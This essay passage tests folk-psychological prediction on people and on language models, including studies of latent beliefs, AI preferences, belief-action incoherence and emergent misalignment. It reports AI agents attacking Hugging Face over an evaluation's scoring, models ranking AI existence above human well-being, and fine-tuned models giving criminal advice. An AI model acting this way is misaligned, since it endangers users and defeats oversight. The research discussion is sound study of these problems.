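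Gauker also thinks that what people say they will do is a much better guide to their behavior than a story about what they might believe and want. Andrews applies this to a textbook case in which we predict that Mary will miss a faculty meeting because she can't stand Fred and believes he will be there. Mary may go anyway, because she takes her job seriously or has a tenure review coming up. Someone whose vote depended on her absence would want to know whether she had said she wasn't coming.

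### Models in place of laws

Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith keep beliefs and desires but drop the laws. They borrow from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, who held that scientists often work by building imaginary systems and comparing them with real ones. In *Folk Psychology as a Model* (2005), Godfrey-Smith gives the example of biologists, who build models of natural selection from genotypes, fitness values and assumptions about mating. They can use such a model without believing that any population is exactly like it. Similarly, Tom's flatmate imagines a person with a few hopes, fears and beliefs, works out what that person would do, and expects roughly the same of Tom.

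Maibom used the idea to explain why people who are good at predicting others can't state any interesting generalizations about them. On her account, they know how to use a model and don't need unconscious knowledge of laws. She later distinguished several models, only one of which involves beliefs and desires (described in Andrews, Spaulding and Westra's *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, 2020). A customer in a restaurant predicts what the waiter will do from what waiters are supposed to do. She needs to think about his beliefs and desires only if he does something odd, such as sitting down and eating her food.

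A model doesn't need a hedge. Suppose the flatmate imagines someone with a single want, a belief about the best means to it, and nothing to distract him. This person always makes the attempt, because she has imagined him that way, so there are no exceptions to excuse. But she makes no claim about Tom until she adds that he is enough like this person tonight, and that claim will be false if the telephone rings and distracts him.

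So the hedge now applies to the judgement that the model fits instead of to the generalization, which is about where Hempel put his provisos. This helps somewhat, because a bad fit on Tuesday refutes no law and the flatmate doesn't have to say in general what counts as interference. But she still has to judge, before nine o'clock on a particular evening, whether the fit is good enough. Andrews complains that a hedged law leaves it mysterious how anyone establishes that nothing else is relevant, and it is mysterious in much the same way how anyone judges that a model is "similar enough".

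The larger consequence is for intentional realism. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes a model from its construal, which is how the user takes the model to correspond to the real thing. A driver who wonders whether the driver ahead wants to turn left is trying to predict a turn, and doesn't care what is going on in the other driver's head. A jury asking whether a man feared for his life when he fired does care what was going on in his head. They use the same model with different construals, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that folk psychology itself is committed to nothing. If he is right, drivers' successful predictions are evidence that the model predicts well, but not yet evidence for the jury's construal, which is the one Fodor needs.

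### Traits, roles and records

Andrews goes further and argues that people often predict one another without attributing beliefs or desires. She expects both a bank teller and a cash machine to hand over $100 because that is what they are there for and they have usually done so. A woman whose husband has promised to bring home a bottle of wine can expect him to do it because people generally keep promises that are easy to keep. The man from Arizona could go to the airport relying on the rule that people do what they say they will do.

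People also predict what someone will do from character, stereotypes and the situation. We expect a driver to stop at a red light, and will probably wonder about her reasons only if she drives through it.

Alvin Goldman, who thinks we predict others by simulating their reasoning, defends the usual view. He grants that adults use such rules, but says they are shortcuts that adults have built up by repeatedly attributing mental states. Andrews replies that infants anticipate what people will do, though there is no evidence that infants attribute beliefs, so the rules probably come first. This part of her argument depends on which mental states infants can attribute, and developmental psychologists disagree about that.

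These rules have exceptions too. Tellers faint, and people who fully intend to catch a flight miss it. The hedge in "People do what they say, other things being equal" is as indefinite as the one in the belief-desire law. A frequency, such as Curt's 80 per cent, doesn't need a hedge, but it covers only the circumstances in which someone has counted.

### One evening predicted both ways

It is nearly nine on a Friday, and Tom's flatmate wonders whether he will go to the refrigerator for a beer. He has done so on 40 of the last 50 Fridays, so she puts the chance at 80 per cent. She could also reason that he has been talking about a beer since he got home, thinks there is one in the refrigerator, and has made no promises tonight, so he will go. The two methods agree, but using the record takes less work and gives her a probability.

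Now suppose she drank the last bottle at six. Tom will probably still go to the refrigerator if he doesn't know, but he probably won't if he saw her drink it. She can tell these cases apart by reasoning from what Tom believes. The 50 Fridays don't help her do this, because there was beer on all of them.

She could add a rule that people don't look for something where they have seen it run out. But Tom might instead have read her text message, noticed the empty bottle or heard her apologize, and he might respond by going to the shop, ringing a friend, opening some wine or giving up. Connecting each of these four ways of finding out with each of the four responses takes 16 rules. If all four ways lead to one state, the belief that the beer has gone, and the responses depend on that state, eight connections are enough. A fifth way of finding out would then need one more connection instead of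 four more rules.

This is a reason for using beliefs when circumstances are new. It has little force on an ordinary Friday.

### How well people predict

The best-known failure of everyday prediction concerns Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning, and ordered them to give a man what they believed were electric shocks, rising in steps to 450 volts. He described the procedure to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked how many people would continue to 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2 per cent, and the highest was 3 per cent. In the experiment he published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) continued to the end. Psychiatrists he asked later had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

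Later work qualifies the 65 per cent figure, but the forecasts were still wrong. Nick Haslam and colleagues (2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6 per cent of participants obeyed fully. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the procedure but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In his study, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue past that point, compared with 33 of 40 in the matching version of Milgram's.

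This doesn't clearly count against belief-desire psychology, because nobody knows how the students arrived at their answers. They may have reasoned that people don't want to hurt a stranger, or they may have predicted from character, assuming that most people are decent. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) also report an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones on average than those who had doubts. Some may have claimed doubts afterwards to excuse themselves. But if the doubts were real, a forecaster who knew what each man believed would have predicted better.

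Andrews describes a milder failure in an experiment by Shaun Nichols and colleagues. People who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted $6.29 on average to sell it back, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.60. Observers who watched the procedure on video predicted $4.62 and $3.47, a difference that was not statistically significant. Andrews thinks we predict well in familiar settings and badly in strange ones, and both experiments fit this view.

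Prediction from character also has a poor record. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty on one kind of test correlated with honesty on another at only about 0.23. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed many such studies and concluded that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed 0.30, a level at which behaviour in one situation accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour in another.

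Seymour Epstein objected in 1979 that single occasions are a bad test of a trait. If any two occasions correlate at r, then the averages of two sets of n occasions correlate at

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and n = 9, R is 0.73, so a child's average honesty is fairly predictable. Honesty on the next occasion is less predictable. Nine earlier tests correlate with a single new one at about 0.41, and on the same assumption no number of earlier tests could raise this above √0.23, or 0.48. So if we know that Tom is reliable, we can predict his behavior over a year much better than what he will do tonight.

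Situations may not predict behavior much better. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the effects of changing the situation in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations of around 0.4.

### What stands behind a trait

A realist can accept all these numbers and answer that traits and roles predict behaviour only because of the beliefs and desires behind them. The waiter brings the food because he wants to keep his job and believes that this is how to do it. Andrews and colleagues report that Evan Westra has worked out a version of this view for traits. On his account, to call someone generous is to say that she tends to want to help, to believe that doing favours is good, and to enjoy giving, so learning her character is a way of learning what she is likely to think and want.

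Research on consistency gives this some support. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) watched children at a summer camp and found that many behaved in stable patterns tied to particular situations. One child might be aggressive when other children teased him but not when an adult told him off, and another might do the reverse. Mischel and Shoda explained such patterns partly by what each child expected and wanted in each situation.

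But the answer doesn't distinguish what causes the waiter's behaviour from what the customer uses to predict it. A sailor can predict the tides from a tide table without knowing that the moon's gravity causes them. If customers predict waiters from their role, their success is no evidence for a belief-desire law, even if every waiter acts on beliefs and desires. The realist would have to rely on other evidence, such as the experiments in which strengthening people's intentions changed what they did.

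An experiment could test what people use to predict someone's behavior by changing only his beliefs and keeping his role and past behavior the same. Suppose observers learn that a waiter wrongly thinks the kitchen has closed. If their predictions change by the same amount however he came to make the mistake, they are probably using his belief. If their predictions change only for kinds of mistake they have seen before, Andrews's rules would explain the results better.

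Finding out what lies behind a trait requires a different experiment. One could tell generous people that a charity is a fraud and see whether they still give. One could also compare people who have the same wants and the same beliefs about a particular gift but differ in generosity. If the generous ones still give more, habit or temperament explains part of the difference. The wants would have to be measured separately from the trait, because measuring generosity by asking people how much they want to help would build Westra's answer into the definition of generosity.

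## Predicting AI systems from inferred beliefs and goals

Tom's flatmate can take it for granted that Tom has beliefs, but nobody can assume this about a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. However, researchers can ask a language model many questions about the same case, each in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next. They couldn't do this with Tom, because he would remember his earlier answers.

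Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that experiments of this kind could settle whether a model has beliefs at all. Following Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) says that on this view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) required the hypothesis to explain behaviour well, and emphasized that even very simple creatures could meet this standard, since it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Interpretationism turns Davidson's point about how we attribute attitudes into a test of whether a system has any. For an intentional realist, passing this test isn't enough, because a description can predict behaviour without naming its causes.

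"Well enough" is vague, and good predictions alone can't be sufficient for having beliefs. Wilder, in *do LLMs have beliefs*, notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, as a clock presumably is. He adds that we can rationalize any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. Tversky noticed the same freedom in expected utility theory, and it would make interpretationism as empty as a vacuous hedge. Wilder proposes first specifying how a rational agent's beliefs would be related to its actions, then checking how closely the system fits.

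### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tried this on problems with one unknown that has two possible values, using 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model receives a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it receives part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it receives the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two groups had the higher average result.

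For each case, they collected 16 outputs, each from a different prompt. One was a probability, such as 0.25. Two were choices from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player.

They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs. This is a latent belief, meaning a degree of belief that an observer infers from several outputs of a system and uses to predict its others. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

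logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Some restriction of this kind is essential. Without one, a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, since its decimal places could simply list the 16 answers.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the model to about four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgements.

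They measured success in two ways. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases with different outcomes that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower on both. Their decisions still became more likely to be "yes" as the latent belief rose, but only weakly and with a lot of noise, while strong models' decisions came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite point.

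Smolin and Wilder also tried using two numbers for each case instead of one, and a more flexible relation instead of a straight line. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. This is good evidence that the decisions depended on little besides how likely the disease, the werewolf or the result seemed. If the decisions about some patients had also depended on how sympathetic those patients sounded, for example, a second number should have improved the predictions.

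The most demanding tests measured whether predictions transferred to new kinds of decision, which matters because the belief-desire law is also supposed to hold in cases that nobody has studied. Twelve of the decisions came in three framings, which stated a threshold, the costs of two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with domains, and finally held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable AI models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker AI models, the predictions were significantly less accurate than when the fitting had included the same kinds of decision.

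An observer may be able to infer a model's belief from its stated probability alone, without all its other answers. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers, measured as concordance above chance (0.5). For instance, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

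### A bet and a threshold

Suppose a model offered a bet on a patient's kidney disease would gain 2 points if the patient has it and lose 1 point if not. With a degree of belief p, the expected gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive only if p is above one third. A model with a belief of 0.25 should therefore decline the bet, since it would lose a quarter of a point on average. But if the prompt says to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 0.2, the same model should recommend screening. Someone who saw only the two answers might think that the model had contradicted itself about the patient, although both follow from the same belief.

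Smolin and Wilder built their prompts in matched sets of this kind. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1/(r + 1), and so does a decision in which missing a case of the disease costs r times as much as screening a healthy patient. They used four values of r:

| Points gained if right (r) | Threshold | Expected gain at a belief of 0.25 | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | Decline |
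| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +1.5 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | +4 | Accept |

A model would show a real mismatch if it gave an event a probability of 60 per cent but refused a bet on it that gains 2 points or loses 1, since that bet gains 0.8 points on average. Even this might only show risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder don't say whether refusing the bet is irrational. They found that weaker models often needed a stronger belief to say "yes" when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. Such differences between framings had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined.

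### An error rate in place of the hedge

The belief-desire law allows for failures, but its hedge doesn't say how many to expect. Smolin and Wilder's fitted slope does. In the version they used to test transfer, τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

When α is 0, the odds of a "yes" are the odds of the belief divided by the odds of the threshold, raised to the power β. A belief of 0.25 has odds of 1/3, and a threshold of one third has odds of 1/2, so the ratio is 2/3. If β were 2, the odds of accepting the losing bet would be 4/9, and the model would accept it about 31 per cent of the time. If β were 10, it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. As β grows, the generalization approaches a strict law under which a model with this belief never accepts the bet. The slope also implies that most errors will occur when the belief is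 close to the threshold, which does not follow from any version of "other things being equal".

Hempel argued that a theory of magnetism can't include how often a draught will disturb a hanging magnet. The slope is consistent with his argument, because it comes from counting what particular models did in particular cases and not from decision theory. Earman and colleagues would say that Smolin and Wilder have found a precise statistical regularity and don't need a hedged law, which seems right for these cases.

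But a hedge is still needed outside the cases counted. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all 16 of a model's answers in the required format. GPT-5.6 Terra passed this test in every case, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, passed it in only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases. The measured error rate for Llama leaves out the other 37 per cent, much as the nutrition researchers left out people with nut allergies. It also doesn't cover server failures in the middle of an answer. The fitted model gives an exact rate for how often an AI model's decisions fail to match its beliefs when it answers the question, but doesn't predict when it will answer.

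### How little the test says about desire

In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the payoffs or the rule. An observer predicting these decisions has to infer what the model believes, but can read what it is supposed to want. She only has to attribute something like a desire to follow the instructions. The experiment is therefore a much better test of belief than of desire.

The models also made only single decisions. None had to pursue a goal over several steps, or choose between two of its own wants, as Tom does when his promise conflicts with his thirst. Tom's neighbours would probably regard such conflicts as the hard part of predicting him. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that future work is needed to find out whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other tasks.

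The remaining decision can depend on the model's preferences, because the prompt asks whether to screen the patient without saying how bad either mistake would be. Suppose a model starts to recommend screening when its latent belief reaches 0.1. That threshold corresponds to r = 9, so the model chooses as if missing a case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. The observer has used a separately measured belief to infer a desire, whereas Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to work out degrees of belief.

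Jessica Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts an exchange in which a speaker explains that his group infers a model's utility function from its reported beliefs and its decisions in medical tasks. Someone in the audience objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks only consistent creatures have beliefs, but it wouldn't satisfy a realist, who could say that people's inconsistent answers still come from real states inside them.

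### Preferences inferred from choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models prefer when nobody supplies the payoffs. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders in case a model favoured the first option.

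They fitted a utility to each outcome, but let it vary from one occasion to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. As with the slope in Smolin and Wilder's model, the equation replaces "other things being equal" with a rate at which the system departs from its usual preference.

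Larger models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues tested models for cycles of preference, as Davidson and Carlsmith had done with people. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and reported that some models value the existence of AI systems above human well-being.

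The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers reflect a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking guides anything else the models do. Mazeika and colleagues say that they relied mainly on stated preferences, which come from asking, rather than revealed ones, which come from observing choices with consequences. A critic can rank 500 novels without a single cycle and still choose to watch television instead of reading. To show that a model wants AIs to own property, researchers would have to use the fitted utility to predict what the model does when it has some way of bringing this about.

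Two further findings in the paper suggest that the utilities are more than a ranking. First, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its utilities matched those of a citizens' assembly, and found that the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This experiment has the same weakness as those that strengthened people's intentions and then looked at their behaviour, because the training may have affected later answers in some way other than by changing the utilities. Second, they reported structures inside the models that represent the utilities. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this general approach of matching a model's internal workings to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile to give the results researchers want. If so, a realist can't yet look inside a model to check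 whether a fitted utility corresponds to a desire.

How stable a model's preferences are also depends on how developers trained it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The most advanced general models rarely contradicted themselves. But models that researchers had further trained on narrow sets of examples, to study a particular behaviour, often gave incompatible answers about AI safety and their own inner workings. It is hard to attribute a goal to a system that endorses it in one conversation and rejects it in the next, so experiments on such models may reveal little about the goals of ordinary ones.

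### When stated beliefs and actions come apart

The strongest evidence against using stated beliefs to predict actions comes from betting. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) took open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and asked seven models how likely each event was. They then told the models the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model should bet on an event if its own estimate is higher than the market's, and against it if its estimate is lower. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the wrong side. Most of the models had bet correctly on simple things like a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic.

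Pal and colleagues had the models maximize two different measures of gain, and the directions of the bets under the two measures correlated at around 85 to 90 per cent. The models therefore bet consistently, although their bets did not reliably match their stated beliefs. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B became more likely to abandon an answer when challenged as its confidence in the answer rose, at least on one set of factual questions.

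The models may have bet as they did because their beliefs changed. The prompt gave the market's probability and stressed that the market was fair, which is a reason to move one's own estimate towards it. The belief behind a model's bet might therefore differ from the one it stated before it saw the price.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, designed an experiment that can tell these possibilities apart. They gave small models evidence about a case and asked for a probability five times, without mentioning any decision. In a new conversation they gave the same evidence with the costs of each mistake, and asked for both a probability and an action. In one case, a student has failed every first-year course. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out would cost 1,000, so the threshold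 for helping is

100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091

If the model first says 0.6 and then, once it knows the costs, says 0.05 and withholds support, its action fits its later belief, but that belief has changed for no good reason. If it says 0.6 both times and withholds support, its belief is stable but its action doesn't follow from it. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested made both kinds of error. They then trained the models further on examples that combined each model's earlier probability with the action it implied. This made the models substantially more coherent, often even in subject areas and framings that the training had left out.

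This result bears on the charge that the belief-desire law is true by definition. A small model can state a belief, be told clearly which outcomes count as good, and still choose an action that the two together rule out. Training can make such choices less common. An interpretationist may reply that the untrained model had only sentences about probability, and that training gave it real beliefs. But then we discovered empirically that the trained model has beliefs, and Lewis located the empirical content of common-sense psychology in roughly this kind of discovery.

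A stated belief can also be incomplete. Suppose Tom says every evening that the chance of finding a beer in the refrigerator is 50 per cent, but he looks only on evenings when there is one. His actions show that he knows more than he says. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, based a test on this idea. If a stated probability reflects all the information a model has about whether a patient is ill, then among patients given the same probability, the model's decision to diagnose should be unrelated to who is ill.

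They applied it to four models and four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's decision helped predict the patient's condition even when the stated probability was already known. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama-4 Scout, but by only about 5 per cent for GPT-5 when it reasoned at length. They also tested whether the models' choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed, and only one clearly failed.

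The test assumes almost nothing about the models' goals except that the value of an action depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. An interpreter cannot say that a model likes diagnosing patients over 60 for its own sake, because preferences like that could rationalize any pattern of decisions. Passing the test would show only that a rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices. A system capable of deliberately misreporting its beliefs could also pass.

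People who doubt that models have beliefs also point out that the models' probabilities don obey the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder cite Chacha Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) for this. In the medical tasks, Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested the rule that the probability of a disease must equal the average of its probabilities in each group of patients, weighted by group size. The models broke this rule much more than a statistical program did, including models whose decisions fit their beliefs well. A model's decisions can therefore fit its beliefs even when those beliefs don't fit each other. An observer predicting a single decision needs the relevant belief to guide the action, but often doesn't need it to agree with every other belief.

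These failures differ from Smolin and Wilder's success partly because the studies used different models. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, while Smolin and Wilder's best results came from later models. The tests also have different standards. In a betting test, it is an error for a model to state a probability of 0.4 and act as though it were 0.6, whereas a fitted latent belief allows for this mismatch if it is regular. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so they convert them to a number or a choice on a slightly different scale for each kind of question.

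A probability stated in one conversation is also an imperfect guide to the belief behind a decision in another. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case from scratch several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave for the same case came from differences in the reasoning they had just produced.

### Motives assigned after the event

In all these studies, researchers use some of a system's outputs to predict others. Explanations of what AI agents have already done instead infer a motive from known behavior. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to have wanted to understand how an evaluation's scoring worked. An explanation like this may well be correct, but the attack alone can't confirm it, because anyone who picks a motive after the event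 will pick one that fits.

Pietroski and Rey's demand for independence applies here too. Messages in which the agents discussed the scoring beforehand would support the explanation, just as Tom's visit to his doctor would support the claim that he was reluctant to drink. Better still, researchers could use the motive to make a prediction. If the prompt fully explains the scoring, agents that want to understand it should have less reason to break in, while agents that want to steal the answers should have as much reason as before. Researchers could state in advance what each motive implies, then run the prompt with and without the full explanation in a closed test environment.

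Even this test would require measuring belief. If the agents read the prompt's explanation of the scoring and attacked anyway, they might have wanted the answers, or they might have wanted to understand the scoring but not believed the explanation.

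## Persona and policy descriptions as rival predictors of AI agents

Smolin and Wilder predicted capable models' decisions well from an inferred belief, but they didn't test whether a different kind of description would have predicted them as well. An observer might ignore beliefs and predict from a model's character or its past behavior. Tom's flatmate does this when she reasons that he is reliable, or counts his last 50 Fridays.

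A persona description summarizes the character, traits or role a system displays, such as "this model behaves like a patient, rather cautious doctor". We use it to predict the system by asking what such a character would do next. A policy description states what the system does in each kind of situation. It can be a function fitted to past inputs and actions, which might give a 94 per cent chance that the model recommends screening when a patient is over 60 and has diabetes. Such a function doesn't explain the prediction, and we can trust it only for patients like those in the data. A policy description can also be a set of written rules that a developer intends its system to follow. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude.

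Belief-desire, persona and policy descriptions overlap. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A full persona description would therefore include some beliefs and desires. Claude's constitution, as they point out, describes a character and a set of values, so it is a persona description as well as a policy description. The three kinds of description differ in where the observer starts: belief-desire descriptions start from attitudes to particular things, persona descriptions from a type of character, and policy descriptions from a rule for each kind of situation.

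### Asking a model how its characters will behave

Social scientists have begun to use language models to play people in simulated experiments. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict how its characters will act. It used the trust game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player chooses how much to return. Sending more shows more trust.

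Three models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Gemma 2 27B) role-played 50 invented people as the first player. Each person had details such as age, education and political views, plus randomly assigned scores on five personality traits. The researchers separately asked the models which sorts of people would be most trusting, and compared the models' rankings with those from the simulated games. Rank correlation runs from 1, when two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one reverses the other.

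The correlation was 1 for openness to experience and negative for education in every model, however the researchers phrased the question. Explaining the rules of the game beforehand lowered the median correlation across nine attributes from 0.80 to 0.40 in two of the models and barely changed it in the third. These figures are rough, because dividing 50 people among several levels of education leaves few at each level, and an attribute with only two levels, such as citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

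The models also had trouble predicting how a single character would act. Mannekote and colleagues had the models predict their own transfers over one to six rounds with a partner who always returned a fixed sum. In most cases, the average error grew with the number of rounds.

Writing the expected behaviour into the role does not reliably fix this. Adding the models' own stated expectations to the prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1 in the smaller one, but lowered it to about zero in Gemma. When the prompt contained slightly altered expectations instead, no model's play correlated with them at more than 0.30.

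None of this is a counterexample to the belief-desire law. The beliefs are about how people of various kinds behave, and an actor can be wrong about how old men behave and still play one consistently. The experiment is evidence against getting a persona description by asking the model for it. An observer who had watched the games might have written a better one. Mannekote and colleagues also suggest that models that reason at length before answering may do better than the ones they tested.

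The prompt for the single-round games required the player to include its belief, desire and intention in its answer. Transcripts like these would allow a more direct test, in which a reader sees only the belief and desire and guesses the amount.

### What a character predicts after narrow training

Persona descriptions have done much better at accounting for a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about many subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance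 advice, one model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

Suppose an observer had seen only the training examples and tried to list the beliefs and desires behind them. She might have written that the model has false beliefs about brakes, or that it wants drivers to come to harm. Neither implies anything about the advice it would give on money. If she had instead asked what sort of character gives people dangerous advice about their brakes, she could have expected bad advice about money too.

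A defender of belief-desire prediction can reply that the observer should have attributed a more general desire, to harm people, which gives the same prediction. That's true, but the training examples fit the narrow desire equally well. The reason to prefer the general one comes from knowing which traits go together in the characters that people write about. The persona description therefore helps the observer choose between lists of desires, and needn't replace them.

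Nobody predicted this effect in advance. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley discovered it by chance. "It has become an evil character" was therefore an explanation after the event, like the motives that METR assigned to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and its support has to come from what researchers later predicted with it.

One such result comes from Betley and colleagues' own control experiment, which fine-tuned a model on the same kind of insecure code but with requests that presented it as material for a course on security. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Someone relying on a persona description would expect this, because a character who writes faulty code for a class isn't malicious, while someone who looked only at the code would expect no difference. But the contrast may depend on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*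 (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on a smaller model and found misaligned answers at least as common after the educational version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) as after the insecure one (1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

Other evidence comes from inside the models. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in which researchers can look for directions, or features, that correspond to a trait. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o for ones that became more active after bad training. The most influential normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four other models both toward and away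 from misalignment, raising the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent in previously aligned models. They also searched a training corpus for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tried removing the persona instead. He had a model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. When he kept the shared part out of the model's activations during bad training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. But removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may be less clean, in Woodward's sense,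 than it looks. Perhaps the misaligned answers disappeared only because the model had learned no bad behaviour that could spread.

The label "evil" does not reliably predict particular answers, though. Nadaf reports that in Betley and colleagues' original experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a list of 48. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect was broad but uneven, and that a model's activations on a question before the bad training gave some indication of how badly it would answer afterwards.

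The kind of misbehaviour varies too. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects to reporting a single rate of misalignment and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. A persona description covering all of them would need to be much longer than one word.

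### Characters that drift

Generalizations about an AI's persona have exceptions, even when the persona is usually stable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual persona of a helpful assistant. The researchers then measured this resemblance during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

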